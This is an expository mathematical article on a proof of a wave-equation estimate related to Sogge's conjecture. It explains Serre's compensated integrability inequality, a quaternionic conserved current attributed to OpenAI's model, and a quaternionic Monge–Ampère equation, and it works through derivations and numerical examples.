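The converging shell shows that the annular estimate would be false without any logarithm. At a time s before or after the focus, the integral of |u|^(p_c) over space is about 1/s times its initial value, so the wave contributes ds/s to the integral over time. Wang uses a shell that focuses at time 3/2, which gives, on each side of the focus,

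∫ ds/s from 1/R to 1/2 = log(R/2).

The p_c-th power of the constant in the annular estimate must therefore grow at least like log R, so the constant must grow at least like (log R)^(1/p_c). In three dimensions this lower bound is (log R)^(1/3), which is larger than the factor (log R)^(1/6) from Yung's crossing wave trains.

The proof gives the upper bound (log R)^(2/p_c). For n = 3 and R = 1000, the lower and upper bounds are about 1.9 and 3.6, ignoring constants. The two logarithms in the upper bound come from two stages of the final comparison of energies. Wang notes that the focusing example does not settle whether the second logarithm is necessary. The answer would not affect Sogge's conjecture.

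Above p_c, the shell has no logarithmic growth, and Beltran and Saari (2022) report that analysts expect the full saving of 1/p, with no ε. Interpolation from the annular estimate does not give the full saving because it leaves a factor of (log R)^(2/p).

### Serre's inequality for conserved matrix fields

Proving the annular estimate is the harder task. Wang finds a precedent for the argument in a theorem of Denis Serre, who studied matrix fields from fluid dynamics. Serre's theorem uses only real variables, and its proof takes a few lines.

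Let Ω be a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space, with n ≥ 2. At each point x of Ω, let A(x) be a symmetric n × n matrix that is positive semidefinite, which means that none of its eigenvalues is negative. Suppose that A varies smoothly with x and that each column of A, regarded as a vector field, has zero divergence. As in the flow of an incompressible fluid, as much of each column then enters any small region as leaves it. At a boundary point with outward unit normal ν, the vector Aν lists the outward fluxes of the columns. In *Divergence-free positive symmetric tensors and fluid dynamics* (2017), Serre proved that

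∫_Ω (det A)^(1/(n−1)) dx ≤ (F / (n|B|^(1/n)))^(n/(n−1)), where F = ∫_∂Ω |Aν| dS.

Here |B| is the volume of the unit ball, and dS denotes integration over the boundary.

Without the condition on the columns, the inequality fails. If A = μI, where I is the identity matrix and μ is a positive bump that vanishes near the boundary, then the flux F is zero but the left side, ∫ μ^(n/(n−1)) dx, is positive. The condition excludes this example because the columns of μI have divergences ∂μ/∂x₁, …, ∂μ/∂xₙ. A conserved field that is large somewhere inside Ω must carry flux to the boundary.

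Serre calls this effect compensated integrability. Positivity alone gives (det A)^(1/n) ≤ tr(A)/n, where tr(A) is the sum of the diagonal entries. This controls only the power 1/n of the determinant, and conservation of the columns raises that power to 1/(n−1). Serre asked whether the determinant could be even more integrable, and *On a question of D. Serre* (2019) gave a negative answer.

The proof uses an auxiliary function whose Hessian has a prescribed determinant. Let g = (det A)^(1/(n−1)), which we assume is positive, and let M = ∫_Ω g dx. Let ρ be the radius of a ball with volume M, so that |B|ρ^n = M. Think of g as the density of sand on Ω, to be moved so that it fills this ball with density 1. By a theorem of Yann Brenier, the rearrangement that minimizes the total squared distance traveled sends each point x to ∇ψ(x), the gradient of a convex function ψ.

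If ψ is smooth, the change-of-variables formula gives

det D²ψ = g,

where D²ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ. This is a Monge–Ampère equation, an equation that prescribes the determinant of that matrix. Every grain of sand lands in the ball, so |∇ψ| ≤ ρ.

By the definition of g, we have det A = g^(n−1), and therefore

det(A D²ψ) = g^(n−1) · g = g^n.

The matrix A D²ψ has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix A^(1/2) D²ψ A^(1/2), and none of them is negative. Their product is g^n and their sum is tr(A D²ψ). The arithmetic–geometric mean inequality then gives

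g ≤ (1/n) tr(A D²ψ).

Because the columns of A have zero divergence, the product rule gives div(A∇ψ) = tr(A D²ψ). Integrating over Ω and applying the divergence theorem,

nM ≤ ∫_Ω div(A∇ψ) dx = ∫_∂Ω ∇ψ·Aν dS ≤ ρF.

Substituting ρ = (M/|B|)^(1/n) turns this into M^((n−1)/n) ≤ F/(n|B|^(1/n)), which is Serre's inequality. For rougher fields, Serre's paper first smooths A and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, then lets both changes shrink to zero.

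When A is the identity matrix, det A = 1 and |Aν| = 1. The left side is then the volume |Ω|, F is the surface area |∂Ω|, and the inequality becomes

|∂Ω| ≥ n|B|^(1/n) |Ω|^((n−1)/n).

This is the isoperimetric inequality, which means that a ball has the least surface area of any region with the same volume. In the plane, it is (perimeter)² ≥ 4π · area. If Ω is a ball, no sand has to move, and every step of the proof is an equality. In *Compensated integrability* (2018), Serre removed the assumption that Ω is convex, which extends the result to every region with a smooth boundary.

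Equality also holds for matrix fields other than the identity. *Some geometric inequalities by the ABP method* (2023) restates Serre's description of these fields when they are smooth, strictly positive and divergence-free. They are the cofactor matrices (det D²v)(D²v)^(−1) of the Hessians of smooth convex functions v whose gradients map Ω onto a ball centered at the origin. The cofactor matrix of a Hessian always has divergence-free columns, and OpenAI's proof uses a quaternionic version of this fact.

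The boundary term is also essential. *Compensated Integrability in bounded domains ; Applications to gases* (2024) points out that constant positive matrices violate any bounded-region version of the inequality with only the divergence on the right side. Such a matrix has zero divergence but a positive determinant.

### The three parts of OpenAI's proof

Serre's inequality contains the critical exponent of the wave equation. If A is comparable to μI, its left side is comparable to

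∫ μ^(n/(n−1)) dx = ∫ μ^(p_c/2) dx.

Setting μ = |u|² for a wave u would turn this into ∫ |u|^(p_c) dx, the integral in the annular estimate. But Serre's inequality does not apply, because the columns of |u|²I have zero divergence only where |u| is constant. OpenAI's model instead found a larger matrix field that satisfies a conservation law and has the square of a filtered wave as one entry.

This field, the current, replaces Serre's matrix A and forms the first part of the proof. The model attached two real auxiliary variables to each of the n + 1 coordinates of space and time, for a total of 12 variables when n = 3. The current is positive semidefinite, and its columns have zero divergence in all these variables together. After some smoothing and a small positive correction, its diagonal entry for time is the density μ, which measures the square of the wave after a filter has selected a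 range of directions.

The second part supplies the potential, the counterpart of ψ. Fixing time and its two auxiliary variables leaves 3n others, which form a fiber. On a region of each fiber, the proof solves a Monge–Ampère equation whose right side is a constant times μ. Wang points out that this involves no transport of mass, unlike Serre's proof. The matrix of second derivatives has quaternion entries, so its determinant has degree n even though the fiber has 3n real variables. The solution lies below a fixed background by an amount called the depth, which is roughly μ^(1/(n−1)). In three dimensions, the density is roughly |u|², so the depth is roughly proportional to |u| and the product of the two is roughly proportional to |u|³. The energy is the integral of this product over the fiber.

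The third part is an integration by parts. As in Serre's proof, it produces an interior term with a favorable sign and a flux through the boundary. The fiber region is periodic in x, so its only boundary lies in the auxiliary directions. The filter makes the wave's contribution there very small.

This last part is longer than Serre's because it uses a different potential, which leads to a different kind of inequality. Serre's potential depends on every variable in the conservation law, so integrating gives a single inequality between numbers. OpenAI's potential is defined separately on each fiber, so integrating over a fiber leaves time and the two auxiliary variables free. This gives a differential inequality for the energy as a function of those three variables. A comparison argument then bounds the energy at times 1 to 2 by the energy at time 0.

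The other difference is how the proofs use positivity. Serre can apply the arithmetic–geometric mean inequality because D²ψ has no negative eigenvalues. In OpenAI's proof, the matrix of second derivatives is positive within each fiber but may not be positive once it includes derivatives in the three remaining variables. The determinant of the full matrix then has no definite sign, and the model added a correction to the energy that cancels this determinant exactly.

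## A conserved quantity that keeps the interference between waves

To adapt Serre's argument, the proof needs a matrix field that is positive semidefinite and has zero divergence in every column. The wave equation already comes with a field that has the second property. For a real solution ψ, physicists use the stress–energy tensor, a symmetric matrix with one row for time and one for each space coordinate:

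T_tt = ½(ψ_t² + |∇ψ|²), T_tj = −ψ_t ψ_j, T_jk = ψ_j ψ_k + ½δ_jk(ψ_t² − |∇ψ|²).

Subscripts on ψ denote derivatives, and δ_jk is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. The zero divergence of the columns expresses conservation of energy and momentum. But T is not always positive. Two equal waves travelling in opposite directions along the x₁ axis form a standing wave, and at certain moments ψ_t = 0 everywhere. At those moments T₂₂ = −½ψ₁², which is negative wherever the wave has a slope, so Serre's use of the arithmetic–geometric mean inequality fails.

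OpenAI's model obtained positivity by adding variables. It filtered the wave in many ways at once and used the added variables to label the filters. The resulting conservation law relates different filters to one another, as well as different points and times.

### The size and slope of a mode

A mode is a single oscillation e^(i(x·ξ − t|ξ|)). Since the main argument treats one narrow cap of directions at a time, one can choose axes with x_n along the center of the cap and write x′ for the other n−1 space coordinates. In place of t and x_n, Wang uses the null coordinates

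t̄ = (x_n + t)/√2 and x̄ = (x_n − t)/√2.

A wave that moves exactly along the axis depends only on x̄. In these coordinates the wave equation becomes 2 ∂²ψ/∂t̄∂x̄ + Δ′ψ = 0, where Δ′ is the Laplacian in x′, and every mode takes the form

exp(iκ(x̄ + v·x′ − ½|v|² t̄)), with κ = (ξ_n + |ξ|)/√2 and v = ξ′/κ.

The number κ gives the size of the frequency, and the slope v gives its direction. A mode traveling at an angle θ to the axis has |v| = √2 tan(θ/2), so an angle of about 8 degrees corresponds to a slope of 0.1. The coefficient −½|v|² makes the two terms of the wave equation cancel.

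The next step replaces this equation by a system with only first derivatives. Let f₀ = ∂ψ/∂x̄, and let f′ be the gradient of ψ in x′. Then

2 ∂f₀/∂t̄ + div′ f′ = 0 and ∇′f₀ − ∂f′/∂x̄ = 0.

The equation on the left is the wave equation. The one on the right holds because the order of differentiation does not matter. In a single mode, the state f = (f₀, f′) is a multiple of (1, v), so the ratio of its components gives the direction of travel.

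One can write the system as Σ_a C^a ∂_a f = 0, where a runs over the coordinates and each C^a is a symmetric matrix of constants. Because of this symmetry, every real solution has a conserved quadratic flux. Multiplying the left equation by f₀, taking the dot product of the right one with f′, and adding gives

∂(f₀²)/∂t̄ + div′(f₀ f′) − ½ ∂|f′|²/∂x̄ = 0.

This is a special case of a flux that K. O. Friedrichs introduced in 1954 for symmetric systems in general.

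### An imaginary step along a light ray

OpenAI's proof uses the same quadratic expressions for a different purpose. For a constant state w = (w₀, w′), they give the vector

q = (w₀², w₀w′, −½|w′|²)

in the coordinates (t̄, x′, x̄). This vector points along a light ray. In null coordinates |x|² − t² is equal to |x′|² + 2t̄x̄, and substituting q gives w₀²|w′|² − w₀²|w′|² = 0. When w₀ is not zero, it is the ray of the mode with slope w′/w₀.

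The proof then moves the coordinates by −iq. In one variable, e^(iξx) evaluated at x − iy is e^(ξy) e^(iξx), so an imaginary step changes the amplitude of an oscillation but not its phase. A step in an arbitrary direction would magnify some modes and shrink others. For a step along q, the exponent of a mode changes by

κ(−½|w′|² + w₀ v·w′ − ½|v|²w₀²) = −½κ|w′ − v w₀|².

The right side is minus a square, so no mode grows. A mode whose slope is w′/w₀ keeps its size, and every other mode shrinks by a Gaussian factor in the difference between its slope and w′/w₀.

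The geometry of light rays explains the sign. A mode's crests travel at speed 1 in its own direction, so its phase is constant along its own ray. Along a ray at an angle α to that direction, the phase changes over a time h by

h|ξ|(cos α − 1),

which is never positive. An imaginary step of the same length therefore multiplies the mode by exp(−h|ξ|(1 − cos α)), or about exp(−h|ξ|α²/2) for small angles. Slope coordinates turn this approximate Gaussian into an exact one.

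Mathematical physicists had used imaginary displacements of waves before. *Windowed Radon Transforms, Analytic Signals and the Wave Equation* (Kaiser and Streater, 1992) extended waves to complex coordinates and obtained localized wavelets that also solve the wave equation. The labels of each wavelet give its initial position, direction of motion and average frequency. *Eigenwavelets of the Wave Equation* (Kaiser, 2004) showed that the imaginary part of a point in space-time controls the shape of a pulsed beam. As that imaginary part approaches the light cone, the beam can concentrate as tightly as desired around a single ray.

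### What sets the width of the filter

The proof uses two real states, w₁ and w₂, and adds their displacements, so the two Gaussian weights multiply. To combine the exponents, one introduces a symbol k with k² = −1 and sets

r₀ = w₁₀ + k w₂₀ and ζ = w₁′ + k w₂′.

Each mode then acquires the weight

exp(−½κ|ζ − v r₀|²) = exp(−½κ|r₀|² |ζ/r₀ − v|²).

For fixed r₀ ≠ 0, this is a filter centered at the slope ζ/r₀. Its width is about

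(κ|r₀|²)^(−1/2).

At this distance from the center, the weight has fallen to e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The width depends on the frequency and on |r₀|², the length of the imaginary step in the t̄ direction. A longer step increases the effect of the difference between two rays, and a higher frequency makes the phase more sensitive to that difference.

When κ is comparable to R and |r₀|² = 1, the width is comparable to R^(−1/2), the angular width of a wave packet. If |r₀|² is instead comparable to 1/R, the width does not depend on R, so the filter lets through a fixed range of directions. The formula therefore covers every angular scale from a single packet to a whole cap.

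The center ζ/r₀ may have a k-part even though every slope v is real. If the center is real, both states have the same slope and the two displacements follow the same light ray. A k-part c contributes a factor exp(−½κ|r₀|²|c|²), which is the same for all modes with the same κ.

The construction also multiplies each mode by κ^((n−1)/2). The square of the weight then has the integral

∫ κ^(n−1) exp(−κ|ζ − v r₀|²) dζ = π^(n−1),

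where ζ ranges over its 2(n−1) real components. The result does not depend on κ or v, so the family of filters as a whole gives every mode the same total weight.

### Quaternions and the three slots

The construction now has two square roots of −1. Multiplying by i shifts the phase of a wave, while multiplying by k mixes the two states. The numbers i and k must be different to keep these operations separate. The quaternions, a number system with four real components, contain both.

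A quaternion is an expression a + bi + cj + dk with real a, b, c and d. Addition works component by component, and multiplication follows the rules

i² = j² = k² = −1, ij = k, jk = i, ki = j.

Reversing the order of any of the last three products changes its sign, so ji = −k. For example, (1 + i)(1 + j) = 1 + i + j + k, but (1 + j)(1 + i) = 1 + i + j − k. The conjugate of a quaternion a + bi + cj + dk is a − bi − cj − dk. Multiplying a quaternion by its conjugate gives a² + b² + c² + d², which is the square of the quaternion's size. The size of a product is the product of the sizes.

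The auxiliary variables come from the flux formula, with the complex state (r₀, ζ) in place of a real one:

Y = r₀², P = r₀ζ, Z₋ = η − ½ζ·ζ.

They correspond to t̄, x′ and x̄ respectively. Space and time have n+1 coordinates, but r₀ and the n−1 components of ζ give only n independent numbers. The passive coordinate η supplies the missing one, and the filter does not depend on η.

Each auxiliary variable has the form p + kq, with two real components. Joining it to its physical coordinate x gives

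x + (p + kq)i = x + pi + qj.

Each physical coordinate therefore has three real variables, in the 1, i and j positions of one quaternion, with the k position empty, for a total of 3(n+1) real variables. Complex coordinates would not suit this structure because three real numbers cannot be divided into pairs.

In the original coordinates, Wang writes τ, P and Z for the auxiliary variables of t, x′ and x_n. Then Y = (τ + Z)/√2. The filter is centered at W = P/Y = ζ/r₀, and its width depends on y = |Y| = |r₀|². The states (r₀, ζ) and (−r₀, −ζ) give the same Y and P, but this causes no ambiguity because they also give the same displacement and filter.

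### Why the field is both positive and conserved

Let F be the solution f of the first-order system, evaluated at the displaced point. If a state changes slightly, the displaced point moves, but a suitable imaginary change in the physical coordinates can move it back. For component ρ of state ℓ, the derivative that combines the two changes is

D_ℓρ = ∂/∂w_ℓρ + i Σ_a (C^a w_ℓ)_ρ ∂_a.

Since F depends only on the displaced point, D_ℓρ F = 0. The complex conjugate F̄ depends on the conjugate point, which does move, so D_ℓρ F̄ is generally not zero. With F̄ as coefficients, the proof defines two complex vector fields,

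L_ℓ = Σ_ρ F̄_ρ D_ℓρ, for ℓ = 1 and 2.

The product rule gives

div L_ℓ = 2i w_ℓ · Σ_a C^a ∂_a F̄ = 0.

The sum vanishes because F̄ satisfies the system: the matrices C^a are real, and a constant displacement of a solution is still a solution.

The matrix field in the state variables is

B = Re(L₁L₁* + L₂L₂*),

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. If L = a + ib with real vectors a and b, then the real part of LL* is aaᵀ + bbᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues. B is therefore a sum of four real squares and is positive semidefinite.

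Applying the product rule to each LL* gives two terms in the divergence of the matrix's columns. The term with div L vanishes. The other term, the derivative of the conjugate field along L, equals −i times the quadratic flux of F and is purely imaginary. Taking the real part, which makes the matrix real and positive, removes this term, so the columns are divergence-free.

The change from states to auxiliary variables could still break the conservation law, because each column in the new coordinates combines old columns in a way that varies from point to point. The error involves the second derivatives of the new coordinates, and B weights the derivatives in the two states equally. For Y = (a + kb)², differentiating twice in a gives 2 and differentiating twice in b gives 2k² = −2, so the two cancel. The same happens for every other auxiliary variable. With a single real state, the error would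 equal the quadratic flux, which is generally not zero.

### The current

Wang shows in Proposition 2.1 that, wherever Y ≠ 0, the current A₀ is a smooth, positive semidefinite matrix field of size 3(n+1), and each of its columns has zero divergence over all 3(n+1) physical and auxiliary variables.

In quaternion form, A₀ = χχ*, where χ is a column with one quaternion for each physical coordinate. It is a sum over modes, and each term contains the conjugate of the mode, the weight

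(κ/y)^((n−1)/2) exp(−½κy|W − v|²),

and a vector that depends on v and W. In null coordinates this vector is (1, (v + W)/2, −½W·v). The formula also rotates the mode's phase within the quaternions, which does not change its size.

The three slots of a physical coordinate a all have the same diagonal entry, |χ_a|², and the entries between different slots of the same coordinate are zero. The real matrix has rank at most four at every point, however many modes the wave contains, so its ordinary determinant is zero. Applying Serre's inequality directly to A₀ would give no useful bound, so the proof uses the time–time entry and a quaternionic determinant instead.

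For a wave u, the time–time entry is

A₀,tt = |S₀u|² + |S₁u|².

The operators S₀ and S₁ are Fourier multipliers. S₀ contains the weight above times the real part of (1 + ½W·v)/√2, and S₁ contains the same weight times the k-part. If W is real, S₁ is zero and the entry is the square of one filtered wave. For the small slopes and centers near the middle of the cap, the real-part factor in S₀ is close to 0.7. Where the Gaussian is also not too small, one can divide by the multiplier and recover the original wave.

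The time column of the conservation law has the form

∂A₀,tt/∂t = −(divergence of the column's other entries in the other 3n + 2 variables).

In three dimensions there are 11 other variables. Under the law, when the density for one filter falls at one point, the lost amount flows to other points and other filters.

Every column of the current is tangent to the surfaces on which the passive coordinate is constant, so multiplying the current by a function of this coordinate creates no divergence. The proof uses this to cut off the current in the auxiliary directions while preserving the conservation law.

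Wang also credits a conserved current in Kaiser's 1990 book *Quantum physics, relativity, and complex spacetime*. Kaiser's current applies to positive-energy solutions of the Klein–Gordon equation, a wave equation for particles with mass, and its conservation law holds in physical space-time. The law in OpenAI's proof also includes derivatives in the auxiliary variables. This law depends on the modes being exact exponentials, which they are not on a general curved space.

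### Two modes that interfere

If the wave consists of two modes with contributions χ⁽¹⁾ and χ⁽²⁾, then

A₀,tt = |χ_t⁽¹⁾|² + |χ_t⁽²⁾|² + 2 Re(χ_t⁽¹⁾ χ̄_t⁽²⁾).

The construction adds the filtered modes before squaring, so the cross term remains, and its sign still depends on the relative sign of the modes. Where the filtered time components are equal and opposite, the cross term completely cancels the sum of their squares.

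For example, take two modes of equal amplitude with κ = 1000 and slopes 0 and 0.1 in one of the x′ directions. Setting W = 0 centers the filter on the first mode and gives the second a relative weight of exp(−5y). The table shows the resulting range of the density, as a multiple of the first mode's density alone.

| Filter variable y | Width in slope | Relative weight of second mode | Lowest density | Highest density |
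|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 3.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 1.014 |

A wide filter keeps almost all the interference, while a narrow one isolates the first mode. Both are part of the same current.

The interference also changes with time. The two modes have frequencies |ξ| of about 707.1 and 710.6, so at a fixed point their phases drift apart by about 3.5 radians per unit of time. If they are in phase at y = 0.01 at time 0, the density there is 3.81. By time 0.89 they are out of phase, and the density has dropped to 0.002.

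The squares |χ_t⁽¹⁾|² and |χ_t⁽²⁾|² do not depend on t or x, because each mode has constant size. The whole change comes from the cross term, which obeys its own conservation law. To derive this law, Wang applies the proposition to the sum of the modes and then to each mode separately. Subtracting the two single-mode currents leaves the matrix field

χ⁽¹⁾χ⁽²⁾* + χ⁽²⁾χ⁽¹⁾*,

whose columns also have zero divergence. Unlike the full current, this field need not be positive. Its time–time entry is the signed cross term, so integration by parts applies to the interference between any pair of modes.

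### Many overlapping waves

When many waves overlap, the cross terms can add up to much more than the squares. When n = 3 and R = 1000, roughly 1000 packets of height 1 meet at the focus of the converging shell. Their squares add up to 1000, and the cross terms from the 499,500 pairs contribute another 999,000. If the packets had random signs instead, the cross terms would mostly cancel.

The square function is the same in both cases, so a proof based on it needs another estimate to recover the effect of interference. The current itself differs between the two cases whenever the filter is wide enough to let all the waves through.

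Wang suggests that this may be one reason the coherent energy method works so well. Induction on scales passes information about interference from one scale to the next through a chain of inequalities, each of which may lose some of the cancellation. The conservation law, by contrast, is an equality that contains every cross term. Wang's comparison is a heuristic, and the proof does not depend on it.

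The L² norm also squares the sum of the waves, but its conservation fixes only the total of |u|² over space, so it does not prevent focusing. The current has many more entries, and conservation in all variables links them to the density. The proof can therefore integrate the density against a potential that becomes large where the wave is concentrated.

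## The auxiliary equation: a determinant equation over the quaternions

To find the potential that it pairs with the density μ, the proof solves a partial differential equation that does not appear in the conjecture. In news coverage of OpenAI's announcement, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, described this newly constructed auxiliary equation as the key to the proof. On each fiber it is

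det H(B₀ + u) = λμ, with u = 0 on the boundary.

From here on, u denotes the unknown in this equation, a real function on the fiber, and not a wave. H is the quaternionic Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with quaternion entries, B₀ is a fixed background potential, and λ is a large constant. The equation has exactly one solution for which H(B₀ + u) is positive definite. This solution is negative inside the region, and its depth −u is large where the density is large.

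A string sagging under a load is a simpler example of the same effect. Suppose u″ = g on the interval from −1 to 1 and u is zero at both ends. If g = 2, then u = x² − 1, which has depth 1 in the middle, and doubling g doubles the depth. In OpenAI's equation, the depth grows more slowly than the density when n > 2.

### The quaternionic Hessian

For the quaternion x_a + p_a i + q_a j, which joins a physical coordinate to its two auxiliary variables, define two operators that combine the three first derivatives,

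G_a = ∂/∂x_a + i ∂/∂p_a + j ∂/∂q_a and Ḡ_a = ∂/∂x_a − i ∂/∂p_a − j ∂/∂q_a.

The quaternionic Hessian of a real function v is the matrix with entries

H_ab(v) = G_a Ḡ_b v.

It has one row and one column for each physical coordinate, so its size on a fiber is n × n. On the diagonal, the mixed derivatives cancel because ij = −ji, which leaves

H_aa(v) = ∂²v/∂x_a² + ∂²v/∂p_a² + ∂²v/∂q_a².

Ma and Zhu (2026), in *The Dirichlet problem for quaternionic Monge–Ampère equations on flat quaternionic quotients*, write out the other entries. With ∂x₁ as shorthand for ∂/∂x₁, and so on, the entry in row 1 and column 2 is

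H₁₂(v) = (∂x₁∂x₂ + ∂p₁∂p₂ + ∂q₁∂q₂)v + i(∂p₁∂x₂ − ∂x₁∂p₂)v + j(∂q₁∂x₂ − ∂x₁∂q₂)v + k(∂q₁∂p₂ − ∂p₁∂q₂)v.

Exchanging the two coordinates changes the sign of the i, j and k parts, so H₂₁ is the conjugate of H₁₂. A matrix with this symmetry is Hermitian.

The quaternionic Hessian contains less information than the ordinary one. A fiber has nine real variables when n = 3, so the ordinary Hessian has 45 independent entries. The quaternionic Hessian has three real diagonal entries and three independent quaternions off the diagonal, for a total of 15 real numbers.

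Positivity is therefore a weaker condition than convexity. Every convex function has a quaternionic Hessian with no negative eigenvalues. For a single coordinate, the function −x² + p² + q² also has a positive quaternionic Hessian, −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, but it is not convex because it curves downward in x.

### The Moore determinant

The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix of ordinary numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. For quaternions the order of multiplication matters, so ad − bc and ad − cb can differ. *Valuations on convex functions and convex sets and Monge-Ampere operators* (2017) explains that no determinant over non-commutative numbers keeps all the usual properties.

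Hermitian matrices avoid most of the difficulty. If the diagonal entries are the real numbers c₁ and c₂, and the other two are a quaternion c and its conjugate c̄, the order does not matter because cc̄ = c̄c = |c|². The Moore determinant of this matrix is

c₁c₂ − |c|².

A Hermitian quaternionic matrix of any size has real eigenvalues, and its Moore determinant is their product. For example, if c₁ = 3, c₂ = 2 and c = 1 + j, then |c|² = 2, the Moore determinant is 4, and the eigenvalues are 1 and 4. The matrix also acts on the eight real components of a pair of quaternions. As a real 8 × 8 matrix, it has each eigenvalue four times, so its ordinary determinant is 4⁴ = 256.

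With a single coordinate, the quaternionic Hessian is the Laplacian of v in three real variables, so det H(v) = g becomes Poisson's equation, Δv = g. With two coordinates, det H(v) is H₁₁(v)H₂₂(v) − |H₁₂(v)|², which contains products of second derivatives. Replacing v by −v leaves this expression unchanged, so if v solves the equation, −v does too. Requiring H(v) to be positive definite excludes one of them.

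Real and complex Monge–Ampère equations are much older and better understood, but neither fits the current. Wang explains the choice of a quaternionic equation by counting factors. The Moore determinant on a fiber has degree n, with one factor for each physical coordinate. The ordinary Hessian on the same fiber has size 3n, so its determinant has degree 3n. If all 3n eigenvalues were equal, each would have size μ^(1/(3n)) for a density μ. For n = 3, depth times density would then be a wave's height to the power 20/9, but the conjecture requires the third power. A complex Hessian would need the real variables to come in pairs, but each coordinate has three.

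For Hermitian matrices A and B, let A : B be the real part of the trace of AB. If A is the current and H(v) is the quaternionic Hessian of v, then A : H(v) is a sum of real second derivatives of v, with the real entries of the current as coefficients. As in Serre's proof, this sum is the divergence of a vector field, so one can integrate by parts in real variables even though the determinant is quaternionic.

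### The equation on one fiber

On the fiber over a given t and τ, the variables are the point x in the periodic box and the 2n real components of P and Z. Let s = |τ|, and let a = K/R, where K is a large constant that does not depend on R. The proof solves the equation for a < s < 4, on the region

|W|² + |Φ/a|² < 1/100.

Here W is the center of the filter and Φ is the passive coordinate, both expressed in terms of τ, P and Z. In the coordinates W and Φ/a, the region is the same ball of radius 1/10 on every fiber. In the original variables, its width is of order s in n−1 complex directions and of order a in the remaining one. The region's boundary, which Wang calls the fiber wall, lies only in the auxiliary directions.

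The density μ is the time–time entry of the current after three changes:

1. A spatial average smooths the current over distances of about 1/R.
2. A cutoff leaves the current unchanged where |Φ/a| ≤ 1/100 and removes it where |Φ/a| ≥ 1/20.
3. A fixed positive matrix field, multiplied by R^(−50n), makes the density positive everywhere.

All three preserve the conservation law, because averaging in x commutes with differentiation, the cutoff depends only on the passive coordinate and so creates no divergence, and the added field is a cofactor matrix with divergence-free columns. Without the added field, the right side of the equation would be zero wherever the cutoff removes the wave, so H(B₀ + u) could not be positive definite there. The field's coefficient is extremely small, 10^(−450) when n = 3 and R = 1000.

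The background potential is B₀ = λ|Φ|², with λ = R^(30n). If Φ were p₁ + kq₁, then |Φ|² would be p₁² + q₁², and its Hessian would have H₁₁ = 4 and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank one, since it has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The actual Φ is a more complicated function of P and Z, but it is holomorphic (it has a complex derivative), so by the chain rule the Hessian of |Φ|² still has rank one at every point. For example, where W = 0, the only nonzero entry of H(B₀) is 2λ, in the row and column of x_n.

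### How the critical exponent appears

Suppose for the moment that u curves equally in every direction, so that H(u) = αI for some positive number α. The background has one positive eigenvalue β, comparable to λ, and n−1 zero eigenvalues. Adding α to each of them gives

det H(B₀ + u) = (β + α)α^(n−1).

As long as α is at most λ, the right side is comparable to λα^(n−1). Setting it equal to λμ gives

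α ≈ μ^(1/(n−1)).

The constant λ cancels, so its value doesn't affect the answer as long as it is at least μ^(1/(n−1)). It is far larger than that. If the initial data have L² norm 1, the density is at most of order R^(3n−2). For n = 3 and R = 1000, ignoring constants, μ is at most 10²¹ and its square root is at most about 3 × 10¹⁰, while λ is 10²⁷⁰.

The next step turns curvature into depth. Let ρ be the distance from some point of the fiber. The function c(ρ² − R^(−2)) vanishes on the sphere of radius 1/R around that point and has depth c/R² at the center. Its quaternionic Hessian is 6c times the identity matrix, because each of the three real variables of a coordinate contributes 2c. A density of size μ on a ball of radius 1/R therefore produces a depth of order

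R^(−2) μ^(1/(n−1)).

The factor R^(−2) does not depend on the wave. Apart from this factor, the product of depth and density is

μ^(1/(n−1)) · μ = μ^(n/(n−1)).

If a wave has height h, the density is roughly h², so the product of density and depth is roughly h^(2n/(n−1)), which is h to the power p_c. In the plane, doubling the height multiplies both the density and the depth by 4, so it multiplies their product by 16, or 2⁴. In three dimensions, it multiplies the density by 4 and the depth by 2, so it multiplies their product by 8, or 2³.

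The table also shows the case without the background. The n eigenvalues together would have to supply the factor μ, so each would have size μ^(1/n) and the product would be μ^(1+1/n).

| Dimension n | Depth, without the factor R^(−2) | Depth times density | Power of the height | Power without the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | μ | μ² | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | μ^(1/2) | μ^(3/2) | 3 | 8/3 |
| 4 | μ^(1/3) | μ^(4/3) | 8/3 | 5/2 |

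In every dimension, the last column gives the critical exponent for one dimension higher. An estimate at that lower exponent would not imply the estimate at p_c, because interpolation with the simple bounds at 2 and infinity loses a power of R. The rank-one background corrects the count by fixing one factor of the determinant at size λ, so only the other n−1 factors depend on the density.

Despite its size, this potential does not dominate the rest of the proof, because the current has no component in the directions in which Φ changes. If A is the regularized current, then A : H(B₀) = 0 at every point, so the background adds nothing when the proof pairs the current with a Hessian.

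### Comparing two potentials

The solution generally does not curve equally in every direction, so the proof uses a comparison principle to turn the estimate of the depth into a theorem. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be functions with positive definite quaternionic Hessians. If det H(ψ₁) ≥ det H(ψ₂) inside a region and ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ on its boundary, then ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ throughout the region. In the example of the sagging string, 2(x² − 1) has a larger second derivative than x² − 1 and the same values at the ends, so it lies below x² − 1 in between.

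The proof of the principle reduces the nonlinear equation to a linear one. For a positive definite matrix A, the derivative of log det(A + tB) at t = 0 is A^(−1) : B. Integrating this formula along the straight line from H(ψ₂) to H(ψ₁) gives

log det H(ψ₁) − log det H(ψ₂) = M : H(ψ₁ − ψ₂),

where M is the average of the inverse matrices along the line. The left side is not negative and M is positive definite. The difference ψ₁ − ψ₂ therefore satisfies a linear inequality of the same type as Δw ≥ 0, and by the maximum principle it is largest on the boundary, where it is at most zero.

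Suppose now that the density is at least μ₀ on a ball of radius 1/R in the fiber. Compare B₀ + u with

B₀ + c₁ μ₀^(1/(n−1)) (ρ² − R^(−2)),

where ρ is the distance from the center of the ball. If the constant c₁ is small enough, the determinant for this second function is at most λμ₀, and hence at most λμ. On the boundary of the ball the second function equals B₀, while B₀ + u is no larger than B₀. By the comparison principle, B₀ + u lies below the second function inside the ball, so at the center

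−u ≥ c₁ R^(−2) μ₀^(1/(n−1)).

This is the same depth as in the simpler calculation, but here it is a lower bound for the depth of the true solution. The argument uses the density only inside the ball, so nothing on the rest of the fiber can make the solution shallower than this bound.

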